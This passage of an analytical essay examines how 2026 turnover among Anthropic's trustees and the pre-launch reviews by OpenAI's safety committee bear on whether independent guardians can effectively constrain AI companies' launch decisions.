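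The trust has changed even faster. In January 2026 two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, finished their terms, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, joined. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in July. Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Christopher Stubbs filled one of two vacancies in October, less than a month before the company listed its shares.

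Cuéllar's move shows a conflict of interest that the rule against financial stakes does not cover. A trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar went easier on management for this reason, and Anthropic may benefit from an executive who understands the trust. But he went from supervising the company to working for it within about seven months. A waiting period before former trustees could take jobs at Anthropic would reduce the temptation for other trustees.

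Turnover also affects judgment, because new trustees need time to learn how the company tests its models and which managers to believe. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, has served since 2023, but two of his three colleagues joined in the second half of 2026. Stubbs is an astrophysicist who uses AI tools in his research every day. His experience includes membership of JASON, an independent group that advises the US government on defence and technology. He can probably tell strong evidence from weak, but the trust still has no specialist in AI safety.

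Anthropic's executives also have some influence over who joins the trust, because the trustees consult the company before choosing new members. Consultation can help find qualified people, but it may discourage the trustees from choosing someone the executives would find difficult. By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an outspoken AI safety specialist.

The equivalent test at OpenAI is the safety committee's conduct before a launch. An internal advisory group reviews test results and recommends decisions to the company's leaders, according to Longterm Wiki, so managers usually judge a model before the committee does. Zico Kolter's testimony about two requested delays is still the best evidence that the committee acts, and no outright veto is publicly known.

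The committee may have vetoed no launches because it is too weak to refuse one, because managers expect its objections and fix problems before they ask for approval, or because no model has yet deserved a refusal. Records of how managers changed their plans before a committee meeting would help show which explanation is right.

### How much the decisions of 2026 prove

Defenders of the present arrangements can point to real sacrifices. OpenAI interrupted its most important research, and Anthropic accepted a conflict with one of the world's largest customers. Anthropic also announced that it would delay a model by six weeks in the month it listed its shares, when it had strong reason to please investors. A company that cared only about immediate profit would probably have made at least some of these decisions differently.

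Critics can reply that executives appear to have made nearly all of these choices. OpenAI's pauses followed embarrassing incidents, and Anthropic's refusal fitted the reputation that helps it attract customers and staff who care about safety. In such cases, caution can protect a company's long-term profits as well as the public, so the decisions would look much the same if the guardians had no influence.

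The critics are right that we can learn little about guardians from these cases. The executives' sacrifices still had value, because a voluntary pause protects people whatever its motive. A harder case would be a danger that only insiders could see, where delaying would cost billions and earn the company no credit. Nothing OpenAI or Anthropic has disclosed about 2026 clearly fits.

There is also no evidence that guardians overused their power in 2026. Fried and Reiter's fear of overzealous guardians still rests mainly on the examples of Ben & Jerry's and Sam Altman's 2023 dismissal. But guardians who rarely act in public have few chances to be seen overreaching, so their restraint may reflect either good judgment or weakness.

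Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies, which choose what to disclose. Announcing a pause is good publicity, but a launch that went ahead over the safety team's objections may never become public. Some of the most successful interventions may also stay private, such as when a trustee's question to managers leads them to run another test. These missing cases could make guardians look stronger or weaker than they are.

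A comparison with developers that have no guardians would help, but few companies build such advanced models, and those differ in many other ways. Public statements don't distinguish the two groups either. According to Axios, all the leading AI companies signed a letter about pacing development, whether or not anyone independent could hold them to it. A better comparison would follow several developers after they discovered similar dangers and record how long each one waited, what the delay cost and who first asked for the delay.
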